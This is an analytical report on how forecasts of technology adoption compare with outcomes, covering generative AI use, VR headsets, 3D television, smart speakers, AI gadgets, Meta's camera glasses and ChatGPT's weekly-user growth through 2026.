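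Surveys since then show growth in both the number of users and the time they save. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. They estimated that it saved 2.3 percent of all work hours, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. Time saved grew faster than the number of users, which implies that savings per user rose by about a fifth, although the two surveys drew on different panels and the hours are self-reported estimates. Industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher also had about 2.9 points more productivity growth from 2022 to 2025, relative to their earlier trend. Bick and colleagues warn that this does not show that AI caused the growth.

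*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) matched answers from nearly 14,000 workers, surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026, to detailed occupations and tasks. According to its summary, adoption was "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI, but fewer than half of work tasks had adoption rates above 20 percent.

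Sceptics can also cite low adoption by firms, which is partly a result of how surveys word the question. The Census Bureau found that only 5.4 percent of American firms used AI in February 2024, but it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, which would miss a firm that uses a chatbot for emails or accounts. In Europe, where a survey asks about both, *Mind the Gap* finds that five times as many firms use AI for any business purpose as use it for production. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, according to a note by the Federal Reserve (2026).

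Americans began using generative AI faster than they began using PCs or the internet, largely because it was free and ran on devices they already owned. It is unknown whether they have put it to serious use faster than they did the PC, because nobody measured how many hours people spent using PCs in the early years.

### The last third of Americans to go online

Early internet use was a poor guide to how long near-universal adoption would take. Use in the United States rose from 20 percent two years after the 1995 opening to 60 percent after seven, but did not reach 90 percent until around 2021. A forecaster in 2002 who fitted a logistic curve to the first two figures, with a sensible ceiling of 95 percent, would have predicted 90 percent by 2008, about 13 years too early. PC use grew more evenly, from 20 percent in its third year to 70 percent in its 22nd.

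Pew's surveys repeatedly found that the Americans who came online late were mostly older, poorer and less educated than the early users. Early AI use shows similar gaps. In 2024, 18 percent of workers without a bachelor's degree used generative AI at work, compared with 36 percent of those whose highest degree was a bachelor's. The corresponding figures for computers in 1984 were 20 and 43 percent. Workers aged 50 to 64 lagged behind younger ones in both years. Bick and colleagues found that early differences in computer use between occupations and industries lasted for decades.

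Cheaper computers, broadband and eventually smartphones brought many late internet users online. Most Americans who do not use AI, by contrast, already have what they need to use it, but some have not heard of it, and others see no use for it or do not trust its answers.

Employers seem to strongly influence whether people use AI at work. *Mind the Gap* found that workers were more likely to use AI if their employer encouraged it and provided the tools, while training made little difference. Differences in encouragement and in the mix of workers and firms accounted for nearly all of the gap between the United States and Europe. Keen workers may also choose employers who encourage AI, so the effect of encouragement itself is probably smaller than these results suggest. If the effect is real, though, late adoption at work will depend on managers' decisions, which can affect thousands of workers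 at once and which a curve fitted to individual users would not predict.

Software companies can also bring in late adopters without persuading them, by adding AI to products they already use. By late 2024, 14 percent of respondents in the original survey used generative AI built into existing software, such as Microsoft Copilot. Someone who reads an AI summary above their search results may not know that they are using AI, and *Mind the Gap* warns that its survey captures only the use people are aware of. If surveys count such people, penetration could rise quickly through the range where the internet's growth slowed, while hours of deliberate use barely increase. A forecast of the maximum share of people who will use AI has to specify beforehand whether it includes people who don't know they are using it.

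## Virtual reality headsets and 3D television: forecasts that were too high

Mobile phones, PCs and the internet all ended up in most American homes, so a forecaster who studies only those products will expect new ones to succeed. Many analysts thought virtual reality (VR) headsets and 3D television would spread the same way, but neither did. A VR headset covers the eyes with screens and replaces the wearer's surroundings with a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality (AR) devices add images to a view of the real world, and mixed reality headsets can do both. The industry calls all three extended reality (XR).

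### Forecasts and outcomes

In January 2016, months before the first expensive headsets went on sale, the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast in its base case that companies would ship 125 million VR and AR headsets a year by 2025. Its report, *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), put the market including software at $80 billion, about the size of the desktop PC market at the time. In April, the market research firm IDC (2016) forecast more than 110 million headsets for 2020. By December, IDC had cut that forecast to 76 million in *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Expected to Grow*.

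*The Global Economic Impacts Associated with Virtual and Augmented Reality*, by Christensen, Marcik and colleagues, collected other firms' forecasts. Facebook, which owned the headset maker Oculus, funded the study. The forecasts for VR devices shipped from 2016 to 2018 ranged from 17 million (UBS) to 80 million (KZero). The study based its own estimates on those of ABI Research, which expected 64 million VR and AR devices to ship in 2020.

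IDC remained optimistic in its later forecasts. It forecast 35.1 million headsets for 2026 (IDC, 2022) and 9.7 million for 2024 (IDC, 2024), and it expected the 2026 total to exceed the 2021 record of 11.2 million (IDC, 2025).

The outcomes in the table come from two research firms, IDC and Omdia. IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* reported growth of 92.1 percent that year, which implies about 5.8 million headsets in 2020. The counts for 2025 and 2026 are Omdia's, as reported in Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026) and in Sellers (2026), *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026*.

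| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research | 2015 | 2020 | 64 million headsets | 5.8 million |
| Goldman Sachs (base case) | January 2016 | 2025 | 125 million | about 7 million |
| IDC | April 2016 | 2020 | 110 million | 5.8 million |
| IDC | December 2016 | 2020 | 76 million | 5.8 million |
| Gartner | February 2022 | 2026 | a quarter of people spend an hour a day in the metaverse | 2 percent at most, on a generous count |
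| IDC | December 2022 | 2026 | 35 million | 1.9 million in the first half |
| IDC | March 2024 | 2024 | 9.7 million | about 7.4 million |
| IDC | March 2025 | 2026 | over 11.2 million | 1.9 million in the first half |

In April 2016 IDC forecast 9.6 million VR headsets for that year, close to its December estimate of 10.1 million. But its April forecast for 2020 was 19 times too high, an error that the first year's sales did not reveal.

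After 2021, IDC repeatedly forecast that growth would soon return. It expected headset shipments to rise 31.5 percent in 2023, but they fell 23.5 percent. It expected them to rise 44.2 percent in 2024, but they rose 10 percent. In December 2024, IDC (2024) forecast shipments of 7.7 million mixed reality headsets for 2025, and six months later IDC (2025) forecast 3.3 million.

Omdia did better over short periods. Its analyst Jijiashvili (2023) expected consumer headset sales to fall 13 percent in 2024, and *Reality check for VR* (Jijiashvili, 2024) reported a 10 percent fall. Omdia's count of headsets still in use had also stopped growing. But like other forecasters, Omdia pushed back its long-range forecasts. In 2023 it expected a recovery from 2026, and by June 2026 it expected growth in standalone headsets, which need no PC or console, to resume in 2028.

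### The metaverse prediction

Gartner (2022), a research and advisory firm, predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people (about two billion) would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment. The metaverse was meant to be a shared virtual world that people would enter through their devices. Facebook had renamed itself Meta after it a few months before the forecast.

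Gartner's definition covered any device, from headsets to tablets, so a generous test of the prediction would count online game worlds. Roblox, one of the largest, reported about 150 million daily users in late 2025, just under 2 percent of the world's population. Counting every online game and video call would raise the share a lot, but by that standard the prediction might already have been true in 2022. Gartner expected people to move these activities from separate services into a single environment, which does not exist.

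The closest attempt was Horizon Worlds, Meta's own virtual world for its Quest headsets. Fortune (2022), drawing on internal documents that the Wall Street Journal had obtained, reported that most users did not return after the first month. Meta had hoped that users would build worlds, but fewer than 1 percent were doing so, and most of those worlds never had a visitor. Fortune (2023) reported a weekly retention rate of 11 percent. Meta had cut its target for monthly users from 500,000 to 280,000, but Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 in autumn 2022.

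### Headsets shipped and headsets in use

The table gives yearly shipments in millions. The IDC column covers all VR and AR headsets, including glasses with built-in displays, while the Omdia column covers only VR and mixed reality headsets. The 2022 IDC figure comes from IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023). Several of the other figures are calculated from published growth rates and market shares.

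| Year | IDC | Omdia |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10.3 | |
| 2020 | 5.8 | |
| 2021 | 11.2 | |
| 2022 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| 2023 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| 2024 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | | 6.3 |
| First half of 2026 | | 1.4 |

IDC noted that no year between 2016 and 2021 had similar volumes. Shipments of Meta's Quest headsets fell 42.3 percent in 2025 (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026, *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*), and demand narrowed to keen gamers.

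The firms agree that headset shipments fell again in 2026, but their estimates of the decline differ. Omdia's figures imply that shipments roughly halved in the first half of the year. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) implies a fall of 23 percent in the second quarter, and Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports 18 percent. Even Omdia's June forecast of 6.2 million headsets and display glasses for 2026 already looks too high. Companies shipped 39 percent fewer of these devices in the first half than a year earlier, and they would have to ship about 9 percent more in the second half than a year earlier to reach the forecast.

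Shipments are also a poor measure of use. In December 2024 Omdia estimated that people were actively using 21.9 million VR headsets worldwide, 8 percent fewer than a year before. Companies had sold 6.9 million headsets during the year, so about 8.8 million must have dropped out of use, or 37 percent of those in use at the start. In 2023 the number in use held steady at 23.6 million while companies sold 7.7 million, so about a third must have dropped out of use. Some owners will have replaced an old headset with a new one, but Omdia blamed the 2024 decline mainly on how few owners of the Quest 2, Meta's best-selling model, had upgraded.

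Reports from inside Meta are consistent with this. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that more than half of Quest headsets were no longer being used six months after purchase. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta sees engagement issues with Quest headsets* cites a Washington Post report that new owners were using them for only a few weeks.

Omdia's worldwide count gives a rough upper limit on ownership of working, regularly used headsets in the United States, which has about 130 million households. If every active headset were in a different American home, one household in six would have one, and if half were, one in twelve would. Ownership is higher among the young. In spring 2023 the investment bank Piper Sandler found that 29 percent of the American teenagers it surveyed owned a VR device, but only 14 percent of those owners used it weekly and 4 percent daily, so about 4 percent of all the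 teenagers surveyed were weekly users.

### Apple's headset and Meta's losses

Apple started selling its mixed reality headset, the Vision Pro, in February 2024 at $3,499. IDC had expected it to help drive that year's recovery. Apple's share of 2024 shipments was 5.2 percent, or roughly 385,000 headsets. Counterpoint Research (2025) found that Vision Pro shipments fell in the last quarter, when consumer electronics usually sell best, although sales to businesses picked up. By the second quarter of 2026, Apple had 2.6 percent of the mixed reality category. Better screens and Apple's brand were not enough to create a mass market at $3,499, but these sales don't show how a good headset would sell at a tenth of that price.

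Meta reported that Reality Labs, its division for headsets and glasses, lost $10.2 billion in 2021, $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. The division's revenue stayed around $2 billion a year throughout. The losses include research on glasses, so they overstate what Meta spent on VR, but demand clearly did not grow in proportion to the spending.

A company's investment is poor evidence of demand because it reflects what the company hopes for and can afford. Meta's advertising business could cover the losses for years whether or not people wanted headsets. Meta also had a strategic reason to own a platform, since it reaches most of its users through phones that Apple and Google control. In 2022 it estimated that a change to Apple's privacy rules would cost it $10 billion in advertising revenue that year. Investment can also inflate sales figures. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,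 has said that the company sells devices at cost or at a loss to attract users, so some buyers would not have paid a price that covered the cost. AI companies' spending on data centres is poor evidence of consumer demand for the same reasons.

### 3D television

In 2010 television makers began selling sets that could show programmes in 3D, usually with special glasses. The research firm DisplaySearch counted shipments of 2.3 million 3D sets in 2010, 24.1 million in 2011 and 41.5 million in 2012. In 2011 analysts expected yearly shipments to approach 100 million by the middle of the decade.

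Households bought 3D televisions but watched little in 3D. The American sports network ESPN announced in 2013 that it would close its 3D channel because too few people watched. The BBC suspended its 3D programming the same year. It estimated that 1.5 million British households had a 3D set, and that about half of them had watched the opening ceremony of the 2012 London Olympics in 3D. Ordinary programmes drew much smaller 3D audiences. By 2017 the major manufacturers had stopped making 3D sets.

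Manufacturers put 3D into many of their better televisions, so people who wanted a large, sharp screen got 3D as well. Suppose households replace their main television every eight years and a third of new sets have 3D. About 4 percent of households then buy a 3D set each year, and 21 percent own one after five years, even if nobody wanted the feature. If one owner in ten watches something in 3D in a given month, monthly use is 2 percent. The sales figures would look like the early part of an S-curve, but a forecaster who fitted the Bass equation to them would be measuring how often people replace televisions and manufacturers' decisions to include 3D.

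It is easy to make the same mistake with phones and software that have built-in AI features. The number of phones that can run an AI assistant will rise as people replace their old phones, whether or not they use the assistant. A company that wants to show adoption should publish how many owners used the feature in the past week. It should also publish how many of them did so without a prompt from the phone, because a manufacturer can place an assistant behind a button that people press for something else.

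### Four errors in the headset forecasts

Goldman Sachs charted its forecast beside shipments of smartphones from 2004 and tablets from 2010, and pointed out that it assumed far slower adoption than for those very successful devices. The forecast was still 18 times too high. Christensen and colleagues also used smartphones and tablets as the comparison, because they expected people to use headsets for similar things, such as entertainment, communication and work. They estimated that each $100 spent on a phone or tablet added $430 to the economy. Applying the same multiplier to headsets, they calculated that $24 billion of sales would have a total effect of $126 billion in their highest scenario. In their lowest scenario, only the keenest early buyers, Rogers's innovators, bought headsets, and 7.3 million shipped in 2020, the closest of their scenarios to the actual 5.8 million. But sales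 in that scenario rose every year from 1.2 million in 2016, whereas actual shipments in 2020 were little more than half the 2016 level.

Forecasters also mistook the temporary boost from product launches for take-off. Most of the 9.6 million headsets IDC expected to ship in 2016 were plastic viewers that held a smartphone, such as Samsung's Gear VR, which Samsung gave away with some phone orders. Just over two million were more elaborate headsets from Oculus, HTC and Sony. In 2023, IDC attributed the 2021 boost to the Quest 2 and to people stuck at home with money to spend. In both cases shipments fell once these conditions ended.

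The ceilings came from lists of imagined uses. Goldman Sachs added up nine, including 216 million users for video games, 95 million for live events, 79 million for video, 32 million for shopping and 3.4 million for healthcare, when hardly anyone was yet doing any of these things in a headset. The number of people who could attend a concert in VR is the size of the concert audience, which is a poor estimate of how many would rather wear a headset than watch a video. Of the consumer uses, only gaming drew a large audience, and the 21.9 million headsets in use in 2024 were about a tenth of the forecast number of players.

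The fourth error was to ignore owners who stopped using the product. If 35 percent of users quit each year, the number of users in the Bass equation with quitting levels off at 28 percent of the ceiling, using the textbook p and q. A forecaster who left out quitting would overestimate the number of users by a factor of about 3.6. Goldman's forecast of players was about ten times too high, so on this rough calculation quitting explains part of the error. The rest must come from an inflated ceiling or a wrong estimate of the speed of adoption.

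Comparing headsets with smartphones suggests why people stopped.

| | Smartphone | VR headset |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $199 with a contract for the 2008 iPhone | $299 for the Quest 2 at its 2020 launch, $3,499 for the Vision Pro |
| Comfort | Fits in a pocket, and a glance is enough | About half a kilogram on the face, and hides the room |
| Content | Calls, messages and the web from the first day | Mostly games; about $41 spent on content per active headset in 2024 |
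| What it replaced | A basic phone that the owner would soon replace anyway | Nothing, since owners keep their television and console |

Price probably matters least. The Quest 2 cost no more than many phones, and people who stopped using it had already paid. Jijiashvili's firm also found that the cheaper Quest 3S, launched in late 2024, did not significantly boost Meta's sales. It seems more important that the headset did not replace anything essential. Smartphone buyers who disliked some feature still needed a phone, but headset owners who get bored can simply stop using the headset.

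### Early or failed

Some people in the industry argue, reasonably, that headsets are still at an early stage. Mobile phones had reached only 16 percent of Americans thirteen years after launch, and a forecaster in 1990 could have called them a niche product. Headsets also had special problems in 2026. Meta raised Quest prices in April because memory chips had become more expensive. IDC also blames American inflation. New models were scarce. According to Advanced Television's *VR market under pressure as AI smart glasses take-off* (2026), Meta, Apple, Samsung and Huawei have delayed or scaled back headset launches since 2025 in favour of glasses.

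Demand from organisations has also held up better than demand from consumers. IDC found that commercial shipments grew 14.9 percent in 2024 and shipments to education grew 69.4 percent. Counterpoint Research reports that businesses and governments kept buying in 2026, and expects Chinese robotics companies to buy more headsets for controlling robots remotely and recording training data. Demand from organisations could support a lasting business, but Goldman Sachs had expected consumers to supply 60 percent of software revenue.

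The comparison with mobile phones is weaker than it looks, because American phone subscriptions kept growing through the slow years, while headset shipments peaked in 2021. Meta's decision to scale back launches depresses sales, but it may also reflect low use, since Meta knows better than any outside analyst how often people use its headsets and chose to put more effort into glasses.

Better evidence that headsets are still early in their adoption would be a rise in the number in active use during a year with no major launch or price cut, or owners of each new model using it for longer than owners of the previous one did. Upgrades would be evidence too, since people who have tried a headset know what they are buying. In the latest figures, the number in use was falling and few Quest 2 owners were upgrading. A cheaper Vision Pro would be another test, and the recovery Omdia expects depends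 on one. In 2024 Omdia expected that model in 2026, but it now expects it around 2028.

Supporters can also point to glasses. Counterpoint Research reports that shipments of AR devices grew 138 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC found 80 percent growth in display glasses, which it calls extended reality glasses. Most of these devices serve as a private screen for videos and games from a phone or computer, so they are closer to a portable monitor than to the virtual worlds of the 2016 forecasts. Even if they count as a late success for VR, expected shipments are far below the original forecasts. Omdia forecasts that 5 million standalone headsets will ship in 2028 and 3.8 million tethered glasses, which plug into another device, in 2030. Together, that is about 7 percent of the yearly total that Goldman Sachs expected for 2025.

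## Smart speakers and AI gadgets

Smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo, fared better than headsets. They play music and answer spoken requests through a voice assistant. More than a third of Americans own one, and owners kept using them, but mostly for the same few tasks.

### A fast start and a long plateau

Amazon opened sales of the Echo to all Americans in 2015. The market research firm CIRP estimated that they had bought about five million by autumn 2016, enough to put one in 4 percent of homes. The table gives later survey figures from Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) for Americans aged 12 and over. The last column gives smartphone ownership eight years earlier, when smartphones were at a similar stage.

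| Year | Own a smart speaker | Owned a smartphone eight years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 10% |
| 2018 | 18% | 14% |
| 2019 | 23% | 31% |
| 2020 | 27% | 44% |
| 2021 | 33% | 53% |
| 2022 | 35% | 61% |
| 2023 | 36% | 71% |
| 2024 | 34% | 76% |
| 2025 | 35% | 81% |
| 2026 | 39% | 83% |

Smart speaker ownership rose 11 percentage points in the first year of the series, while smartphone ownership rose four. A logistic curve fitted to the 2017 and 2018 smart speaker figures, with a ceiling of 90 percent, gives 38 percent for 2019 and 62 percent for 2020. Actual ownership was 23 percent in 2019 and 27 percent in 2020, and it hardly changed from 2022 to 2025.

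The rise to 39 percent in 2026 may not be the start of a new climb. It only slightly exceeds the sampling error for surveys of about 2,000 people, and half of Edison's sample came from a nonrandom panel. A month later, Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) put ownership among adults at 35 percent in a survey of 5,119 people. Parks Associates, a research firm, found a smart speaker or display in half of homes with internet, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). That figure is higher partly because it includes displays and excludes homes without internet.

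### Low prices, bundles and gifts

Amazon cut the price of its cheapest smart speaker to $50 in late 2016 with the Echo Dot, a small version of the Echo. Google followed with a $49 speaker in 2017, and both companies cut the price of their small models to about $30 for that year's Christmas shopping season. Spotify later gave Google's speaker to its subscribers.

In one season, 4 percent of American adults got their first smart speaker, according to MediaVillage's *Smart Audio Report*. Sixteen percent then owned one, so a quarter of all owners had gotten their first within a few weeks. In 2018, 74 percent of owners had owned their speaker for less than a year, according to PhoneArena's *New report shows that only 18% of adults in the U.S. own*.

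People who get a smart speaker as a gift or giveaway skip the choice in the probit model, because they never have to decide whether it is worth $50. Ownership can spread quickly among people who would not have paid for one, but it slows once the people who are easy to give one to already have one.

Sales also kept growing after new owners became scarcer, because existing owners bought more speakers. The Orchard, citing surveys by NPR and Edison Research, reports that the share of owners with three speakers rose from 17 to 30 percent during 2018. NPR and Edison estimated that American homes had 118.5 million speakers at the end of that year, while CIRP estimated 66 million. One likely reason for the gap is that adults who share a home each report the same speakers.

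### Music, weather and timers

In 2017, 91 percent of smart speaker owners used their device to play music, 90 percent to check the weather, 88 percent to ask general questions and 84 percent to set timers or alarms, according to MarketingProfs' *What Smart Speaker Owners Use Their Devices For*. A quarter regularly used it for eleven or more tasks, and 22 percent used it for one or none. In 2019, music, weather and questions were still the top requests in an average week.

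Unlike headset owners, speaker owners kept using their devices. Radio Ink reported that 69 percent of owners in the 2019 survey used theirs every day. By a standard measure of retention, the product was doing well. The Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News* found that owners were highly satisfied and that 69 percent intended to replace or upgrade their speaker when necessary. It also found that most use was limited to a few simple commands. People did not know what else the speaker could do, the assistant often misheard them, and they struggled to remember the right commands.

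### The $40 billion forecast for voice shopping

In February 2018, OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast that Americans would spend $40 billion a year on shopping by voice in 2022, up from $2 billion. It expected the share of homes with a smart speaker to rise from 13 to 55 percent over the same period. The ownership forecast was too high, but not extremely so, given that Parks put the share at half in 2026.

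The shopping forecast was much worse. In August 2018 The Information, a technology news site, reported internal Amazon figures showing that only about 2 percent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and about 90 percent of those buyers had not done so again. Amazon replied that millions of customers used Alexa to shop. Both statements could be true, since 2 percent of a large customer base is a lot of people.

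Nobody publishes an official total for voice shopping, but the $40 billion forecast must have been far too high. About 100 million Americans owned a speaker in 2022, so they would have had to spend an average of $400 each. If only 2 percent bought anything, each buyer would have had to spend about $20,000.

Surveys suggested wider use. In one reported by Morris (2018), 17 percent of respondents said they used voice services to order takeaway food and 16 percent to research flights or hotels. People who have done something only once may still say yes in a survey, while a company's sales records show whether it became a habit. Smart speakers are also poorly suited to shopping, because the buyer cannot see the product or compare prices and usually has a phone within reach that shows both.

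Amazon sold its devices cheaply because it expected to earn money from what people did with them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. The low prices that drove the fast early growth depended partly on revenue that Amazon expected but never earned.

### Language models in old speakers

Amazon began offering Alexa+, a version of its assistant built on large language models, in March 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Google began replacing the assistant on its speakers with its Gemini models in October 2025. Owners no longer needed to remember exact commands, which removed at least one of the obstacles the Reuters Institute had found.

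Amazon has said that people have two to three times as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the old assistant. The company did not publish the underlying numbers, and the early users had chosen to try the new version, so they were probably more enthusiastic than the average owner. The ratio also does not show whether people now use the assistant for more than music and timers.

Ownership figures can't settle the matter either. Edison's 2026 survey took place in January, before the general release, and owners can use the new assistant on most existing Echo speakers without buying anything. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts a 6 percent fall in worldwide shipments of smart speakers and displays this year, though the firm had earlier expected modest growth. It attributes the decline to weak demand, little new hardware, owners keeping their speakers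 longer, and competition from voice assistants on phones and other devices.

That competition already existed in 2022, when 62 percent of American adults used a voice assistant on some device, according to NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report* (2022). Far fewer owned a smart speaker.

### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

Two start-ups tried to sell portable devices designed around AI in 2024. Humane, founded by former Apple employees, made the AI Pin, a $699 badge with a camera, a microphone and a small projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. It required a $24 monthly subscription, so two years of use cost almost $1,300. The Rabbit R1 was a $199 handheld device with a small screen and no subscription. Rabbit promised that its software would operate other companies' apps for the owner.

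| | Humane AI Pin | Rabbit R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's hopes | 100,000 sold in the first year | 500 sold on the first day |
| Early orders | About 10,000 by the time it shipped | 10,000 on the first day |
| Later count | About 7,000 still with customers in August 2024 | About 100,000 sold by September 2024 |

The figures for the Pin come from reports by the New York Times and The Verge. According to The Verge, customers returned more Pins than they bought between May and August 2024, so the number in use was falling within four months of launch. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. Humane shut down its servers at the end of that month, and the Pins stopped working as assistants.

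Rabbit beat its first-day sales target twentyfold, and anyone tracking only sales would have thought its product was taking off. In September 2024, however, press reports based on an interview with its founder, Jesse Lyu, put daily users at about 5,000, or 5 percent of buyers. Even if the true number was several times higher, most owners did not use the device on a typical day. Rabbit still released a redesigned operating system in September 2025.

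Price does not explain both results, since the R1 cost less than a third as much as the Pin. Reviewers found both devices slow and unreliable. Better models might have fixed that, but buyers would still have needed their phones, which could do nearly everything the two devices did. Soon after the R1's launch, a journalist got its software running on an ordinary Android phone. Given the record of such devices, the forecasts that about 1 percent of households will own an AI memory wristband in 2027 seem plausible.

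### Camera glasses

The glasses that Meta makes with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban and Oakley, have sold far better. They look like ordinary glasses but have a camera, speakers, microphones and an AI assistant that works through the wearer's phone. The first version, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in 2021 and did poorly. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that fewer than a tenth of its roughly 300,000 buyers used it in a given month.

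The second version of Meta's smart glasses went on sale in late 2023 and sold two million pairs by February 2025, according to Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year*. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than seven million pairs in 2025 alone. Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026) counts 7.4 million pairs shipped by Meta and 1.3 million by all other companies. The combined total is still below the 11.2 million headsets shipped at the 2021 peak.

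Early forecasts of AI glasses shipments were too low. As late as September 2025, Omdia's *AI Glasses Market Poised to Hit 10 Million Units in 2026* (2025) forecast shipments of 5.1 million for 2025 and more than 10 million for 2026. Actual shipments in 2025 were 71 percent above the forecast. Omdia then raised its 2026 forecast to more than 15 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026). IDC (2026) forecast 13.6 million pairs without a display.

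The higher forecast now looks doubtful. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) counted 4.2 million pairs in the first half of 2026, up 127 percent on a year earlier. To reach 15 million for the year, second-half shipments would have to be almost 60 percent higher than the total of about 6.9 million that Omdia's numbers imply for the second half of 2025.

Counterpoint Research estimates faster growth than Omdia, with shipments up 263 percent in the first half (Horne, 2026, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*). It also estimates that shipments of models without a display were 22 percent higher than in the second half of 2025, whereas Omdia's figures imply that the total market shrank by about 40 percent between the two halves. EssilorLuxottica's accounts fit Omdia's growth rate better. The company reported that its revenue from AI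 glasses almost doubled in the second quarter (EssilorLuxottica, 2026). Revenue per pair would have had to fall by nearly half for that to match Counterpoint's growth rate.

Growth then slowed sharply. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports a 20 percent rise in wearables revenue in the third quarter. That category includes the company's hearing glasses, so growth for AI glasses alone could be somewhat higher or lower. Cheaper models may also have held revenue down. Anzolin and Lo Nostro's *Ray-Ban maker EssilorLuxottica beats estimates as tariff refunds boost profit* reports that in June the two companies announced a range starting at $299, which EssilorLuxottica does not make in its own factories. If shipments in the second half also grew 20 percent, the total for the year would be about 12.4 million pairs, above Omdia's old forecast and below its new one.

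Other people's reactions could also lower the ceiling on adoption. In the Bass equation, existing owners can only attract new ones, but AI glasses with cameras can annoy people nearby. Norway's government said in October that it would propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in places such as parks, beaches and schools, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). European data protection authorities asked for clearer signals that a wearer is recording.

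### Competing with the phone

The glasses do a few things more conveniently than a phone, such as taking a picture while the wearer's hands are full, though they do not replace it. They do replace sunglasses or spectacles that many buyers would have bought anyway. Omdia's analysts credit Ray-Ban's appeal and EssilorLuxottica's shops for a breakthrough that Google Glass, an earlier attempt, never had. The smart speaker similarly replaced the kitchen radio and timer, and people could use it with wet hands, whereas the Pin and the R1 did not replace any existing product.

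A forecaster can apply this test before launch by listing the tasks a device would do better than a phone, then asking how often people do them. For the smart speaker in 2016, the list would have included music and timers but not shopping. The test would not have predicted that ownership would level off at about 35 percent, but it would have cast doubt on the $40 billion figure.

As with 3D televisions, Meta's unit sales and EssilorLuxottica's revenue don't show how much owners use the AI, since both include purchases by people who wanted only the glasses.

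Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI is developing a portable device without a screen, which may be the next large test for AI gadgets. The people most likely to buy it already have ChatGPT on their phones. The number of ChatGPT users would therefore be a poor estimate of the device's maximum market, which is limited to people who would carry a second device to use a service they already have.

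## How many people use AI chatbots, 2022 to 2026

More data exists on the use of chatbots than of headsets or smart speakers. OpenAI regularly announces ChatGPT's weekly active users, the number of accounts worldwide that used it at least once in seven days. Several research teams have also surveyed Americans more than once since 2023 to measure the share who say they use a chatbot or, more broadly, generative AI.

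### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The table lists the weekly user totals the company has announced since then, with the average monthly gain from each total to the next.

| Date | Weekly active users | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | about 10 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | about 40 million |
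| August 2025 | 700 million | about 50 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | about 50 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | about 20 million |
| End of July 2026 | 1 billion | about 20 million |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion | about 100 million |

Sam Altman gave the first figure and the one for October 2025 in the same speech, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). The figures for March and August 2025 come from Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, and CTV News dates the 900 million to late February 2026. The August 2024 figure comes from a Korean news report, 문's *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026). That report gives ChatGPT only 500 million users in August 2025, but OpenAI had already announced that number in March.

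The date ChatGPT first reached one billion weekly users is less clear. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), posted on July 31, OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar wrote that the company's models had reached more than one billion active users, but she did not specify weekly use or ChatGPT. OpenAI first made the claim about ChatGPT's weekly users a month later, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Internal figures support the July date. Palazzolo and Woo reported just before Friar's post that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

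The figure of 1.2 billion weekly users dates from at least September 29, when OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentioned it. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave the same figure in an interview on November 2 and said that ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In early December the company was still saying "over 1.2 billion", according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

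Growth was therefore very uneven. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes the slowdown from autumn 2025 to competition and users' dislike of GPT-5. The jump in August and September 2026 is harder to explain. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in that period, and students returned to school, but a change in what OpenAI counts could also have contributed.

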